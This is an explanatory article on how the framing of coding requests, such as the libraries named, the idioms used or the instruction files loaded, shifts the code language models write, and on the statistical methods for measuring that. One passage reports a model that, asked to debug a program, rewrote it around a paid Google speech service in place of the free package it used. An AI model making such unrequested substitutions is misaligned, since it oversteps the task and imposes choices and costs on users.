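# How the wording, libraries and idioms in a programming request change the code a language model writes

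## What does it mean for the framing of a request to change the code?

A large language model is a program that continues a text one fragment at a time, adding whatever its training makes likely to come next. The training text includes a great deal of source code, so the model can write programs from descriptions in ordinary English. Programmers use these models through code assistants. Some assistants complete the line under the cursor, and some answer in a chat window. A coding agent reads and edits a whole repository, runs commands and tests its own work.

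The framing of a request is everything in it besides the job that the program has to do. Requests for the same job can differ in whether they name a library of ready-made code to use, include an old file with its own coding style, or contain many misspellings. The line between framing and job is not always clear, because a detail that looks like framing can settle a question about the job that nobody had noticed was open.

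### What the model works from

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works. Software first assembles a prompt, the full text sent to the model, and converts it into tokens, integers that each stand for a word, a piece of a word or a symbol. The model uses the whole sequence to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software draws one, adds it to the end, and the calculation runs again. This procedure doesn't separate the requirements from the phrasing. An import of pandas, a Python package for tables of data, at the top of a file raises the probability of pandas calls further down, and a sentence asking for pandas raises it through the same calculation.

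The user's own sentence may be a small part of the prompt. The coding agent Codex starts the prompt with a system message, a list of tools and general instructions. It then adds a description of the agent's permissions, any standing instructions from the developer or user, and the current folder and command shell, followed by the user's request. Each item has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, from highest to lowest priority) that indicates how much weight its content should have. Whenever the model outputs a command, Codex runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, so a source file that Codex has opened becomes part of the text the model continues when it writes more code.

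Many projects also keep an instruction file for agents, such as CLAUDE.md for Anthropic's Claude Code or AGENTS.md for Codex. *Agent READMEs* (2025), a study of these files in open-source projects, describes them as a long-term memory for architecture, testing commands and coding conventions. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) explains that the agent finds the file when a session starts and keeps its content in the prompt throughout. A line such as "use pandas for tables" therefore applies to all the code the agent writes in that session. Agents differ in which instruction files they load and when. *Harness Engineering* (2026), which examines the source code of eleven coding agents, found that Mistral Vibe adds an instruction file from a subfolder only once the agent reads something in that subfolder, while OpenHands also loads files that follow other products' conventions.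 Two people who type the same request in the same repository may therefore send their models different text.

These files do change the code that agents write. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, 2026) found that agents follow the instructions in them well. However, the files did not generally raise the share of tasks that agents completed, and they increased the average cost by over 20%.

### Libraries, frameworks, idioms and surface cues

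A library is a package of ready-made code that a program imports. NumPy, a library for numerical work, supplies the average here:

```python
import numpy as np
print(np.mean([2, 4, 9]))   # 5.0
```

A framework is a library that also determines the program's structure. The next example uses the web framework Flask. The programmer writes the function `hello` but never calls it, because Flask calls it whenever a browser requests the page.

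```python
from flask import Flask
app = Flask(__name__)

@app.route("/hello")
def hello():
    return "Hello"
```

Swapping one numerical library for another may touch a few lines, whereas swapping the framework usually means reorganising the program.

An idiom is a customary way of writing something in a language or library. The official glossary of Python calls code "Pythonic" when it closely follows the language's most common idioms, and contrasts a loop that counts positions, a habit from other languages, with one that takes the items directly:

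```python
for i in range(len(names)):
    print(names[i])

for name in names:
    print(name)
```

A surface cue is a feature of a request that can change while the required behaviour of the program stays the same. A library name can be one, and so can an idiom in the surrounding code, a tone, or a detail about the user. Suppose a programmer asks a model to complete this function:

```python
import pandas as pd   # or: import numpy as np

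def spread(values):
    """Return the standard deviation of a list of numbers."""
```

The description of the task is identical under either import, and only the cue differs.

### Same behaviour, an open choice, or an error

In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, Richter and Papadakis (2026) treat a task description as admitting a set of programs, each a feasible reading of it, including the program the user intended. They count two programs as the same if both return the same output for every test input. Under these definitions, changing a cue can have one of three results: the new program may behave the same as the old one, it may behave differently but still be a feasible reading, or it may fall outside the set and be an error.

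The two loops above behave identically, meaning that they print the same lines on the inputs that someone has tried. Whoever maintains the code may still care which one the model writes, and on other tasks one version may run faster.

The standard deviation, a measure of how far numbers spread around their average, shows how a cue can settle an open choice. Take the values 2, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 7 and 9:

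```python
values = [2, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 7, 9]
np.std(values)            # 2.0
pd.Series(values).std()   # about 2.14
```

The average is 5 and the squared distances from it add up to 32. NumPy divides 32 by the number of values, 8, and takes the square root of 4. pandas divides by 7 and takes the square root of about 4.57. According to their documentation, both libraries divide by N − `ddof`, where N is the number of values and `ddof` is a setting. The default is 0 in NumPy, which gives the population formula, and 1 in pandas, for both single columns and whole tables, which gives the sample formula. Setting `ddof=0` in pandas reproduces NumPy's behaviour.

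Neither program has a bug. The population formula is appropriate if the eight numbers are the whole population, and the sample formula if they are drawn from a larger group. The user did not specify which was meant, so the library's default determined the formula. The results differ by about 7% for eight values but only 0.05% for a thousand, so the difference is easy to miss on a large file. For a single value, NumPy returns 0 and pandas returns NaN ("not a number") because the sample formula divides by zero. Either library can compute both formulas, so a user can avoid the problem by stating which one to use.

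A user who repeats a request and gets the same answer each time has learned little about whether the request could be read another way. One task in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, asks for the maximum of a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. In repeated trials by Richter and Papadakis, Claude Sonnet 4.5 always returned the largest number of either type, while the benchmark's tests expected the largest whole number. They also ran three models on versions of MBPP whose descriptions were deliberately ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. For between 50% and 73% of the tasks, depending on the model and the kind of flaw, ten programs in a row behaved indistinguishably. The flaws were artificial, and real requests may be vague in other ways.

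The framing of a request can also cause errors. If a user names pandas and the model writes `pd.std(values)`, copying the form of NumPy's function, the program crashes because `pd.std` doesn't exist. Other faulty programs run but return wrong results. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) traces why models solved 47 problems more reliably after the descriptions lost some detail. In some of these problems, an accurate limit on the size or range of the input had led the model to write an optimised algorithm with a structural bug, such as discarding candidate solutions too early. Without the limit, the model wrote the general algorithm, which was correct.

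### Following an instruction and bias

Bias here means that a cue in the request changes something the user did not ask to change. For example, it would be bias if the model switched the formula for the standard deviation because the user mentioned in passing that the numbers came from a colleague's spreadsheet. If the user asks for pandas and the model uses it, the model has followed an instruction.

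*The Invisible Hand* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which a model made a change nobody requested. One of the team asked several models to debug a Python program for home voice commands that used Dragonfly, a free speech-recognition package. GPT-3.5 added the missing lines. Gemini-1.5-Flash, a Google model from 2024, rewrote the program around Google Speech Recognition, a paid service. A single incident with an old model cannot show how common such substitutions are, but it does show why the complaint that "the code changed" is too broad, since both models changed the code and only Gemini replaced the speech service.

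The standard deviation falls between the two. A user who asks for pandas gets the sample formula because it is the library's default. Someone who knows the default gets exactly what they asked for, but someone who merely likes pandas gets a formula they didn't choose. The request and the program are the same in both cases, so inspecting the code can't show whether the user intended the formula.

### Tests, pass@k and temperature

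Researchers usually judge functional correctness, whether a program does what was asked, by running it against tests. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, argued for this over the older practice of comparing a program's text with a model answer. Countless different programs do the same job, and a comparison of text penalises most of them. In their data, wrong programs often scored higher for textual similarity than right ones did. The team released HumanEval, a set of 164 handwritten Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each, and gave the field its standard formula for pass@k, the probability that at least one of k programs sampled for a task passes all its tests:

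$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{problems}}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

For each problem, the researchers sample n programs, of which c pass. The fraction is the share of possible groups of k programs that contain no correct one, and the 𝔼 takes the average over problems. If 3 of 10 programs pass, the result for k = 1 is 1 − 7/10, or 0.3. For k = 5 there are 252 possible groups, of which 21 contain only failures, so the result is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. The simpler calculation 1 − (1 − 0.3)⁵ gives 0.83, but Chen and colleagues show that it is biased. The formula remains in use. *CodeForge-MA* (2026) applies it and notes that at k = 1 it reduces to the share of correct programs.

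Pass@k scores depend heavily on k. The 2021 model, also named Codex, solved 28.8% of HumanEval problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. Pass@1 is the relevant measure for someone who asks an assistant once and uses what comes back. It has since risen steeply, and in Richter and Papadakis's experiments Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached about 93% on a version of HumanEval with more extensive tests.

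A test suite can miss some effects of a changed cue and count others as errors when they are not. A change of idiom alone does not affect the test results, nor should it. If the tests expect 2.0 for the eight values above, the pandas program fails, although the request allowed its answer. The tests catch a real error only if one of them triggers it. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024) similarly notes that test-based measures depend heavily on the quality of the tests and leave out security, readability and consistency of style. A fall in pass@1 after a change of library may therefore reflect both broken programs and programs based on another valid interpretation of the request.

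Chance adds to the difficulty, because the software draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how much the draw favours the most likely tokens. The software divides the model's raw scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model gives a NumPy call a probability of 0.7 and a pandas call 0.3. At 0.2 the probability of the NumPy call rises to nearly 0.99, and at 2 it drops to about 0.6. A mild preference can therefore look like a fixed rule in an experiment at low temperature. Chen and colleagues found that one of their models did best at 0.2 on pass@1 and at 0.8 on pass@100, where variety helps. Variety also helps a little with choices the request leaves open. When Richter and Papadakis raised the temperature of GPT-4.1-mini from 0.2 to 1.0, the share of MBPP tasks on which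 all ten programs showed the same wrong behaviour fell from 15.1% to 10.3%.

Some recent models no longer offer the setting. OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, lists this change for Claude Opus 4.7, and its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* warns that Claude 5 Sonnet also ignores the setting. An experimenter cannot turn down the randomness of such a model and so has to send every request many times. With paired prompts, which are two requests for the same task that differ in one surface cue, the experimenter has to repeat both before a significance test can separate the cue's effect from sampling noise.

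## How can a difference of style be told apart from a functional error?

Paired prompts give a researcher two sets of programs to compare. The programs may differ in what they do, in how they read, or in both, and each kind of difference needs its own measurement. The usual experiment has five steps:

1. Write pairs of prompts that differ in one cue.
2. Check that both prompts in a pair require the same behaviour.
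3. Send each prompt to the model several times.
4. Run all the programs on the same tests.
5. Compare the structure of the programs separately from their behaviour.

A cue in the request has affected style if it changes the code's structure but not its behaviour. If the behaviour changes, somebody still has to work out whether one of the programs is wrong or the request allowed both.

### Writing the pairs and checking them

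*When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* used GPT-5-mini to rewrite task descriptions from HumanEval and from LiveCodeBench, a collection of competition problems, but kept the original tests. Some rewrites used vaguer words and some added typographical noise, both of which keep the task the same. Others deleted a single requirement, so a program that fails the original tests may be a correct answer to the new prompt. A second model checked whether each rewrite followed its rules, and three researchers who reviewed a sample of 100 agreed with the model's verdict 97% of the time.

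For *ReCode*, an early benchmark of this kind, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) had five people rate each of 150 prompt pairs. For 90% of the pairs, a majority judged that the meaning was exactly preserved. The rewording may therefore have changed the task in up to a tenth of the pairs, and some of the fragility such a benchmark measures may come from the prompts. In one of the paper's examples, the task was to check whether all the numbers in a list differ. Translating the prompt into another language and back produced the phrase "whether all the numbers are different from each other are not", and the model InCoder then wrote a program that returned the opposite of the right answer. The program was still wrong, because the prompt included an example with the correct result. But an error on a garbled sentence is weak evidence of how a model handles an ordinary paraphrase.

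When prompts name different libraries, checking the English wording is not enough. A NumPy prompt and a pandas prompt for the standard deviation can be compared fairly only if both specify which formula to use.

### Repeating the same prompt

An experimenter who never repeats a prompt will credit the cue with differences that sampling noise produced.

In *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation*, Ouyang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT each of 829 problems five times. At the default temperature, 48% of the HumanEval problems had no test on which all five programs gave the same output. Only 21% of the 76 code-generation papers the team read took this kind of variation into account.

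Those models are old, but newer ones can also write different code for the same request, even at temperature 0. Jacopin (2026), in *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code*, repeatedly requested the same data structure at that setting. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote an identical program every time, while Mistral Medium wrote 50 different Python programs in 50 runs. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote six variants in ten runs in Rust. All six passed the same 28 tests and differed only in variable names, comments and code structure, so the variation was purely stylistic. Variation between runs can also affect whether the code works. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of coding agents on web projects, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) passed in one run and failed in another with identical settings at temperature 0.

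Tasks that pass about half the time are the most likely to change outcome between runs. If a task passes with probability p, two independent runs give different results with probability 2p(1 − p). That is 50% for a task that passes half the time, 9.5% for one that passes 95% of the time, and zero for one that always passes or always fails. *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026) withdrew one of its own arguments for this reason. Two training runs had changed the outcome of many of the same prompts, and an earlier analysis had treated this overlap as proof of a real effect. Some overlap was to be expected, because borderline prompts tend to change in any comparison.

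The number of repeats needed depends on the size of the effect. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) ran six coding agents ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from software repositories. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that across 60,000 attempts at these tasks, the pass rate of a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports that a researcher needs about nine runs to detect a 2-point gain on this benchmark and about 36 to detect a 1-point gain. Some models also vary more between runs than others. In three runs of *EvoWeb* (2026), a web-development benchmark, the standard deviation of the overall grade was 0.004 for Claude Fable 5 and about 0.025 for Opus 4.8.

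Running each prompt repeatedly is not enough to show that the cue itself mattered, because a model may react to any change in the text. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) showed this with medical questions. Swapping the patient's gender changed DeepSeek-R1's answer 14.9% of the time, but paraphrasing a single sentence changed it 14.1% of the time, so the first figure alone is not good evidence of gender bias. In a further experiment on two Llama models, 14 of 24 effects exceeded sampling noise, but 12 of those 14 could not be distinguished from the effect of a neutral paraphrase that altered about as much text. Larger edits can also change more answers. On one question, the share of changed answers rose from 6% to 14% as the share of tokens altered by the paraphrase rose from 5% to 60%. A comparison of a pandas prompt with a NumPy prompt therefore needs a third version,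 with an edit of similar size that leaves the library unchanged.

*When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* lacks such baselines, which weakens one of its findings. It used one answer per prompt at temperature 0 and assumed that a repeat would give the same result. On LiveCodeBench, an average of 41 tasks per model went from fail to pass under vaguer wording, and 43 went from pass to fail. The paper interprets this as two real effects that cancel out, but noise, or a general sensitivity to any edit, would produce the same balance. As further evidence, it cites 69 tasks that improved under at least two of the ten models. If the 411 improvements had been spread at random over the 1,055 tasks, about 58 tasks would still have done so, and more if borderline tasks change most easily. The close reading of individual programs shows what was wrong with them, but it can't show that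 the original wording caused the faults.

### Testing behaviour

Both sets of programs need to be run on the same tests, and the tests have to be good. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Functional Correctness*, collected 1,557 distinct programs that five models had written and that had passed every test in a Python benchmark. On reading them, they found that 286, or 18%, were still wrong. Coverage, the share of the code that the tests run, is only a partial safeguard, because a test can run a line without checking its result.

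Tests can also reject good code. Some programs in Jacopin's experiment failed two or three of 64 tests because they printed an object in a slightly different form. Their logic was right, but a rule that counts any failed test as a failed program would score them zero. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) reports that much of the apparent sensitivity to prompts on general benchmarks similarly came from scoring rules that rejected correct answers in unexpected wording. Unreliable tests also add noise. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) points out that a test that fails at random a third of the time will still pass twice in a row in four cases out of nine.

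In differential testing, a researcher runs two programs on the same inputs and compares the outputs. Nobody has to work out the right answers, so software can generate thousands of inputs. Ouyang and colleagues used a version of this method, calculating the share of tests on which all five programs gave the same output and counting matching error messages as equal. This comparison can show that two programs failed the same test with different wrong answers, which pass rates don't show.

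The standard deviation shows what the method catches and misses:

| Input | NumPy default | pandas default | Do the outputs differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 2, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 7, 9 | 2.0 | about 2.14 | Yes |
| 5 | 0 | NaN | Yes |

A tester who tried only lists of equal numbers would conclude that the programs behave alike. The other inputs show that the programs differ but not which one is wrong, and here neither is. If two programs share the same bug, their outputs match and the comparison misses it. The tester also needs a rule for what counts as equal. In Python, `0.1 + 0.2` and `0.3` differ in the last digit, and an exact comparison would report that as a change of behaviour.

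### Why no program can settle every case

It would be convenient to have a tool that takes any two programs and determines whether they always behave the same. No such tool can exist. Suppose that someone had written one, and take any program P with some input data. Now compare these two functions:

```python
def q(x):
    P(data)      # may run forever
    return 0

def z(x):
    return 0
```

If P finishes, `q` and `z` both return 0 for every x. If P runs forever, `q` never returns. Comparing `q` and `z` with the tool would therefore show whether P finishes. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program, so the tool is impossible.

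The result rules out a method that works for all pairs of programs. A person can still prove that two particular programs are equivalent, as with the two loops in the previous section, or try every input when there are few of them and the programs are sure to finish. For most generated code, researchers only check that the programs give the same outputs on the inputs they try.

### Comparing structure

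To compare the structure of two programs, software first turns each one into a syntax tree, which represents the code as nested parts, such as a variable inside a function call inside a loop. Tree Similarity of Edit Distance (TSED) is a score based on the number of edits needed to turn one tree into the other. It runs from 0 for completely different programs to 1 for identical ones.

Paleyes, Sendyka and colleagues (2026), in *Code Roulette*, chose TSED to measure how much the generated code changes as typos and synonyms are added to a prompt. They had first tried BERTScore, which was designed for ordinary prose, but it rated all 26,532 comparisons above 91% and so barely distinguished between them. They also generated five programs from each unaltered prompt as a baseline. On the open-ended tasks they wrote themselves, these programs had a similarity of only about 0.7, even at temperature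 0, so a score of 0.7 after a typo on those tasks would not show that the typo had any effect.

CodeBLEU, which dates from 2020, compares programs by their shared sequences of tokens (with extra weight for the language's keywords), the shared parts of their syntax trees, and the paths by which values pass from one variable to another. Harmless differences can lower the score. Wang, Li and colleagues expect it to drop when a `for` loop becomes an equivalent `while` loop, or when someone inserts code that never runs.

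The scores also miss errors that change little of the code. In the InCoder example above, the correct program ended with `len(set(data)) == len(data)` and the wrong one with `len(set(data)) != len(data)`. Their syntax trees are nearly the same, but they always give opposite answers. Paleyes and colleagues acknowledge that TSED does not measure correctness, and they ran no functional tests. They measured structure because a developer has to review and maintain whatever the model writes. That is a good reason, but a low TSED score alone is not evidence of an error.

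### Static analysers and model judges

A static analyser, a program that looks for flaws in code without running it, can flag a call to a function that doesn't exist, such as `pd.std`, even on a branch that no test reaches. It has the same theoretical limit as the equivalence checker, so on some programs it must miss a fault, raise a false alarm or give no answer. It also has no information about what the user wanted, so it wouldn't flag either version of the standard deviation.

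A model judge is a language model that reads the request and the program and gives a verdict. Judges are attractive when tests are hard to write, and the security company CrowdStrike used one to assess generated code for weaknesses. But judges are also sensitive to wording. *JudgeSense* (2026) found that rewording the judges' instructions reduced their agreement on every task, and that one judge gave conflicting verdicts on more than a fifth of identical prompts. Researchers who use a judge therefore need to repeat its prompts as well, and to compare a sample of its verdicts with people's. Narrow questions help. In the check of rewritten prompts, agreement between judge and researchers was 97% on whether a rewrite followed a rule, but 86% on the vaguer question of whether a developer might plausibly have written it.

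### Worst-case scores

*ReCode* introduced a score that became common in this field. Robust Pass gives credit for a problem only if the model solves it under every one of s perturbed versions of the prompt:

$$\text{Robust Pass} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{x=1}^{M}\left(1 - \frac{\binom{n-g_x}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right)$$

This is pass@k, averaged over M problems, with a stricter count. For each problem x, the model writes n programs for each of the s versions. The first program from every version forms one group, the second from every version forms another, and so on. The count gₓ is the number of groups in which all s programs pass. With one program per version and k = 1, the score is the share of problems that the model solves under all versions.

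Wang, Li and colleagues changed each problem description in ten ways, with five random versions of each, and counted a problem as solved only if the model solved all 50 versions. The best model in their test, CodeGen-16B-mono, solved 30.5% of HumanEval from the original prompts and 12.8% by this standard. Their Robust Drop score measures the loss as a proportion of the original score, here 58%. Their Robust Relative score counts changes in both directions, including failures that become passes.

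The worst-case rule understates the robustness of a model with random output. If a model solves a problem 90% of the time however the prompt is phrased, its chance of solving all five versions is 0.9⁵, or 59%. Robust Pass would then show a large drop even though the wording had no effect. *ReCode* avoided this by always taking the most likely token. If a model doesn't allow that, the experimenter can get a fair baseline by sending the original prompt five times and applying the same rule.

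Robust Pass is still used. *Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code* (2025) treats it as its most important measure, and *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering* (2025) applies it to translation from C to Rust. But according to *Structural Anchors and Reasoning Fragility* (2026), most evaluations report a simpler measure, the change in a final score such as pass@k. For example, *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks* (2026) reports pass@1 and the proportional drop in it. Some recent studies also test the changes task by task.

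### A worked example

Suppose that a model attempts 100 tasks once under prompt A and once under prompt B, with these results:

| | Passes under B | Fails under B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes under A | 70 | 12 | 82 |
| Fails under A | 4 | 14 | 18 |
| Total | 74 | 26 | 100 |

The pass rates are 82% and 74%, and 16 tasks change outcome. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired results of this kind, ignores the 84 tasks with the same outcome under both prompts. If the choice of prompt makes no difference, each of the other 16 is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The exact version of the test calculates how often 16 tosses would split 12 to 4 or more unevenly. There are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible sequences, and 1 + 16 + 120 + 560 + 1,820 = 2,517 of them have four heads or fewer. Doubling this to include splits in the other direction gives

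$$p = \frac{2 \times 2517}{65536} \approx 0.077$$

A split this uneven would therefore occur by chance about 8% of the time. That is above the usual 5% threshold, so the experiment hasn't shown that prompt B is worse, but it hasn't shown that the prompts are equivalent either.

Whether the difference counts as significant depends on the test. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) uses an approximate form of McNemar's test, (b − c)²/(b + c), where b and c are the two counts of changed tasks. For 12 and 4 it gives 64/16 = 4, a p-value of about 0.046, so the same data would count as significant. The exact version is safer with so few changed tasks. A test that ignored the pairing and treated the results as two separate samples of 100 would give a p-value of about 0.17, because it would have to allow for differences in difficulty between tasks, which the pairing removes.

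The direction of changes in outcome matters more than their number. *Escalate on Failure* (2026) compared two set-ups for a coding system on 225 exercises. Outcomes differed on 14 exercises, and all 14 favoured the same set-up (p = 0.0001). Two identical runs of the better set-up differed on only four exercises.

Now suppose that the experimenter sends prompt A a second time and 10 of the 100 outcomes change. The 16 changes between A and B look much less impressive, because about 10 of them would be expected with no change of prompt. It is tempting to subtract and conclude that the cue affected six tasks, but the arithmetic is subtler. Let task i pass with probability pᵢ under A and qᵢ under B, and let D be the expected share of the N tasks on which two runs disagree. Then

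$$D_{AB} - \frac{D_{AA} + D_{BB}}{2} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - q_i)^2$$

If B is as noisy as A, the left side is 0.16 − 0.10 = 0.06. Six tasks that went from always passing to always failing would produce this figure, as would 24 tasks whose chance of passing changed by 0.5. The counts behind 0.16 and 0.10 would each vary by three or four tasks if the experiment were rerun, so the data can't rule out an excess of zero.

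However, the p-value stays at 0.08, because McNemar's test already allows for noise moving tasks in both directions equally often. The evidence for an average drop of 8 points is therefore unchanged, but it doesn't show that B broke the 12 tasks that failed only under B. To identify the affected tasks, the experimenter has to run each prompt many times and compare the pass rates for each task.

### When the data have more layers

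With ten answers per task, 100 tasks yield 1,000 results per prompt. Ten answers to an easy task mostly show that the task is easy, so treating all 1,000 results as independent makes a finding look more certain than it is. For example, *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* warns that its pooled McNemar test, in which one program supplied 64 of the 105 changed outcomes, overstates the significance.

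A mixed-effects model handles such data by estimating the effect of the cue and the differences between tasks at the same time. For the chance P that an answer to task i passes, it might take the form

$$\log\frac{P}{1 - P} = \alpha + \beta x + u_i + v_i x$$

where x is 0 for prompt A and 1 for prompt B. The number β is the typical effect of the cue, uᵢ captures how easy the task is, and vᵢ captures how far its response to the cue departs from the typical one. Researchers can add similar terms for models or for different phrasings of the same cue. They need such a model when the same tasks recur across several conditions and they want to generalise beyond those tasks. With one answer per prompt and a single comparison, McNemar's test is enough.

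Resampling is a simpler option. *Visible Reasoning Is Not a Universal Optimizer* (2026), a study of code for data analysis, repeatedly drew random samples from its 304 queries, keeping all the results for each query together. The spread of the estimates over 4,000 draws gives the margin of error. Neither approach works well with only a few tasks.

Testing many cues also raises the chance of a false positive. If 20 cues have no effect, the chance that at least one will reach the 5% threshold is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. Yang and colleagues ran tests in groups of 12, so they required a p-value below 0.05/12, about 0.004. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is more lenient. It limits the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant, and *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) applies it to all its comparisons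 between pairs of models. A study needs some correction whenever it searches through many cues, models or measures and reports the ones that stand out. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* tested 27 combinations of instructions, which form 351 possible pairs. If a researcher compared every pair and there were no real differences, about 18 pairs would still reach the 5% threshold.

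### What counts as style

To describe style more precisely, Wang, Jiang and colleagues compared programs by five models with human solutions to the same 230 Python tasks. After removing the programs that were wrong, padded or no different in style, they had 1,179 left. Three experienced programmers read these line by line and sorted the differences into 24 types under five headings:

- formatting, such as blank lines and the layout of comments
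- meaning, such as how descriptive the names are
- expressions and statements, such as which function does a given job
- control flow, such as a `for` loop or a `while` loop
- fault tolerance, such as whether the program checks its input

Depending on the model, 66% to 90% of correct programs differed from the human version in at least one way. The most common difference was the choice of function, which affected 54% of the programs by GPT-4 and up to 73% of those by smaller models. In one task, the human solution called a function from the project to compare the start of a file name, while the models used Python's built-in `startswith`. The models may not have seen the project's function. The programmers who labelled the differences initially disagreed on 38% of labels on average, so the categories depend partly on judgement.

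Fault tolerance is not purely a matter of style, because it can change how a program behaves. The paper gives the example of two division functions, one of which crashes when the divisor is zero while the other prints a message. A differential test that included zero would show this difference. Whether the crash is an error depends on whether the request covered that case, so it can't be judged from the code alone.

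The models in that study date from 2024 or earlier. In *Show and Tell*, Bohr (2025) tested a newer one, Gemini 2.5 Pro, by having it write the same command-line tool in 160 sessions. The tool had to read CSV files, check their columns and save some statistics. Only the system prompt changed, with 40 sessions for each of four versions: an empty prompt, instructions to write minimal code, short example functions, and the instructions and examples together.

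| System prompt | Average length in tokens | Docstrings per function or class | Functions per file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 2,560 | 1.00 | 3.2 |
| Examples | 2,036 | 1.00 | 4.4 |
| Instructions | 1,113 | 0.38 | 2.0 |
| Both | 759 | 0.28 | 2.2 |

Within each version, the standard deviation of the length was at most 219 tokens, so these differences are far larger than sampling noise. In a second turn, Bohr asked the model to improve the code's readability, maintainability and error handling. The code grew in every version. With examples alone, the first draft was shorter than with the empty prompt, but it grew by about as much, an average of 268 tokens compared with 266. The average growth was 175 tokens with instructions and 126 with both.

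Bohr reports that 317 of 320 programs passed the functional test, and concludes that prompts can control style independently of correctness. But the test only ran each program on one five-row file and accepted any non-empty output file or any printed statistics. It didn't check the numbers, so a program that calculated the wrong average would have passed. The experiment therefore shows that style can change a great deal while programs keep running, but not that they keep giving the same results.

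The p-values are also not corrected for multiple comparisons. Correction would hardly affect the results for length, but some smaller effects would no longer be significant. For example, the increase in docstrings after revision under the instructions has a p-value of 0.024, but the Bonferroni threshold for the 16 tests of this kind is 0.003. Forty repeats give a good estimate of the noise on this task but can't show how the model would behave on another task.

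The example functions read the data with `pd.read_csv`, so the prompts that demonstrated a concise style also demonstrated pandas. Bohr did not measure which libraries the generated programs imported.

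## Which libraries do models choose, and do they keep the ones a user has chosen?

If a request for the standard deviation of some numbers doesn't name a library, such as NumPy or pandas, the model chooses one, and with it the default formula. A model's library preference is its tendency to use one library more often than others when the task allows several. Some requests include code that already uses a particular library or online service, and the model can keep the user's choice or replace it.

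### What models import when nobody names a library

Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, gave eight models requests that left the choice open. The models, which include GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen-2.5-Coder, all date from 2024 or earlier, so the results describe an older generation. The final version (Twist, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) appeared in the proceedings of a computational linguistics conference in July 2026 with the same main figures.

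The first set of requests came from BigCodeBench, a benchmark of 1,140 practical Python tasks, each with a reference solution. The team removed every task whose description mentioned a library that its reference solution used, which left 525. Each model wrote three programs per task at its default settings, and the team used software to extract the import statements. They didn't test whether the programs worked.

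All eight models used NumPy, pandas and the plotting library Matplotlib most often. Each model used between 32 and 39 libraries across all the tasks, which Twist and colleagues take as a sign of low diversity, given the thousands of popular Python packages. But the reference solutions used only 34 libraries in total, so the tasks may not have required many more.

The second set consisted of five open-ended requests to "write the initial python code" for a project, such as a web server or a web scraper. Each model answered each request 100 times. To see whether the models were passing over good alternatives, the team looked for newer or faster-growing libraries that do a similar job:

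| Job | Usual choice | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Tables of data | pandas, 58% of tasks | Polars, never |
| Plots | Matplotlib, 57% of tasks | Plotly, one task |
| Web server | Flask, 88% of responses | FastAPI, 9% |
| Distributed computing | Dask, 52% of responses | Ray, 16%; Celery, 0.4% |

The averages hide large differences between models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet used FastAPI in 48% of its web servers and Flask in 39%. Five of the eight models wrote a Flask server every time.

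The team judged momentum by how fast each library was gaining GitHub stars, which users give to projects to bookmark them. The team acknowledges that stars are an imperfect measure. They show that Polars was attracting attention, but not that it would have suited any of the 525 tasks better than pandas.

### What "up to 45%" counts

The study's most prominent figure concerns unnecessary use of NumPy. For each model, the team took the tasks on which at least one of the three programs imported NumPy, and calculated how many of them had a reference solution without it. The share ranged from 35% for Qwen-2.5-Coder to 45% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The introduction to the paper describes this loosely as a share of tasks, which could mean several things. Sonnet's 152 mismatched tasks give a different percentage for each denominator:

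| Denominator | Share |
|---|---|
| The 340 tasks on which Sonnet imported NumPy | 44.7% |
| The 305 tasks whose reference solution lacks NumPy | 49.8% |
| All 525 tasks | 29.0% |

A program that departs from the reference solution may be just as good, so none of these figures is an error rate.

There is also an objection to the prompt, which ended with the instruction "Choose, import and use at least one external library." One task asks for lists of random whole numbers, each stored under a letter, and then for the average of each list. Python's standard library can calculate the averages, and so can NumPy:

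```python
import statistics
means = {k: statistics.mean(v) for k, v in data.items()}

import numpy as np
means = {k: np.mean(v) for k, v in data.items()}
```

Only the second version follows the instruction. A model that would otherwise have written the first version had to add a package, and NumPy is an obvious candidate. The instruction could therefore have caused some of the excess that the study measured.

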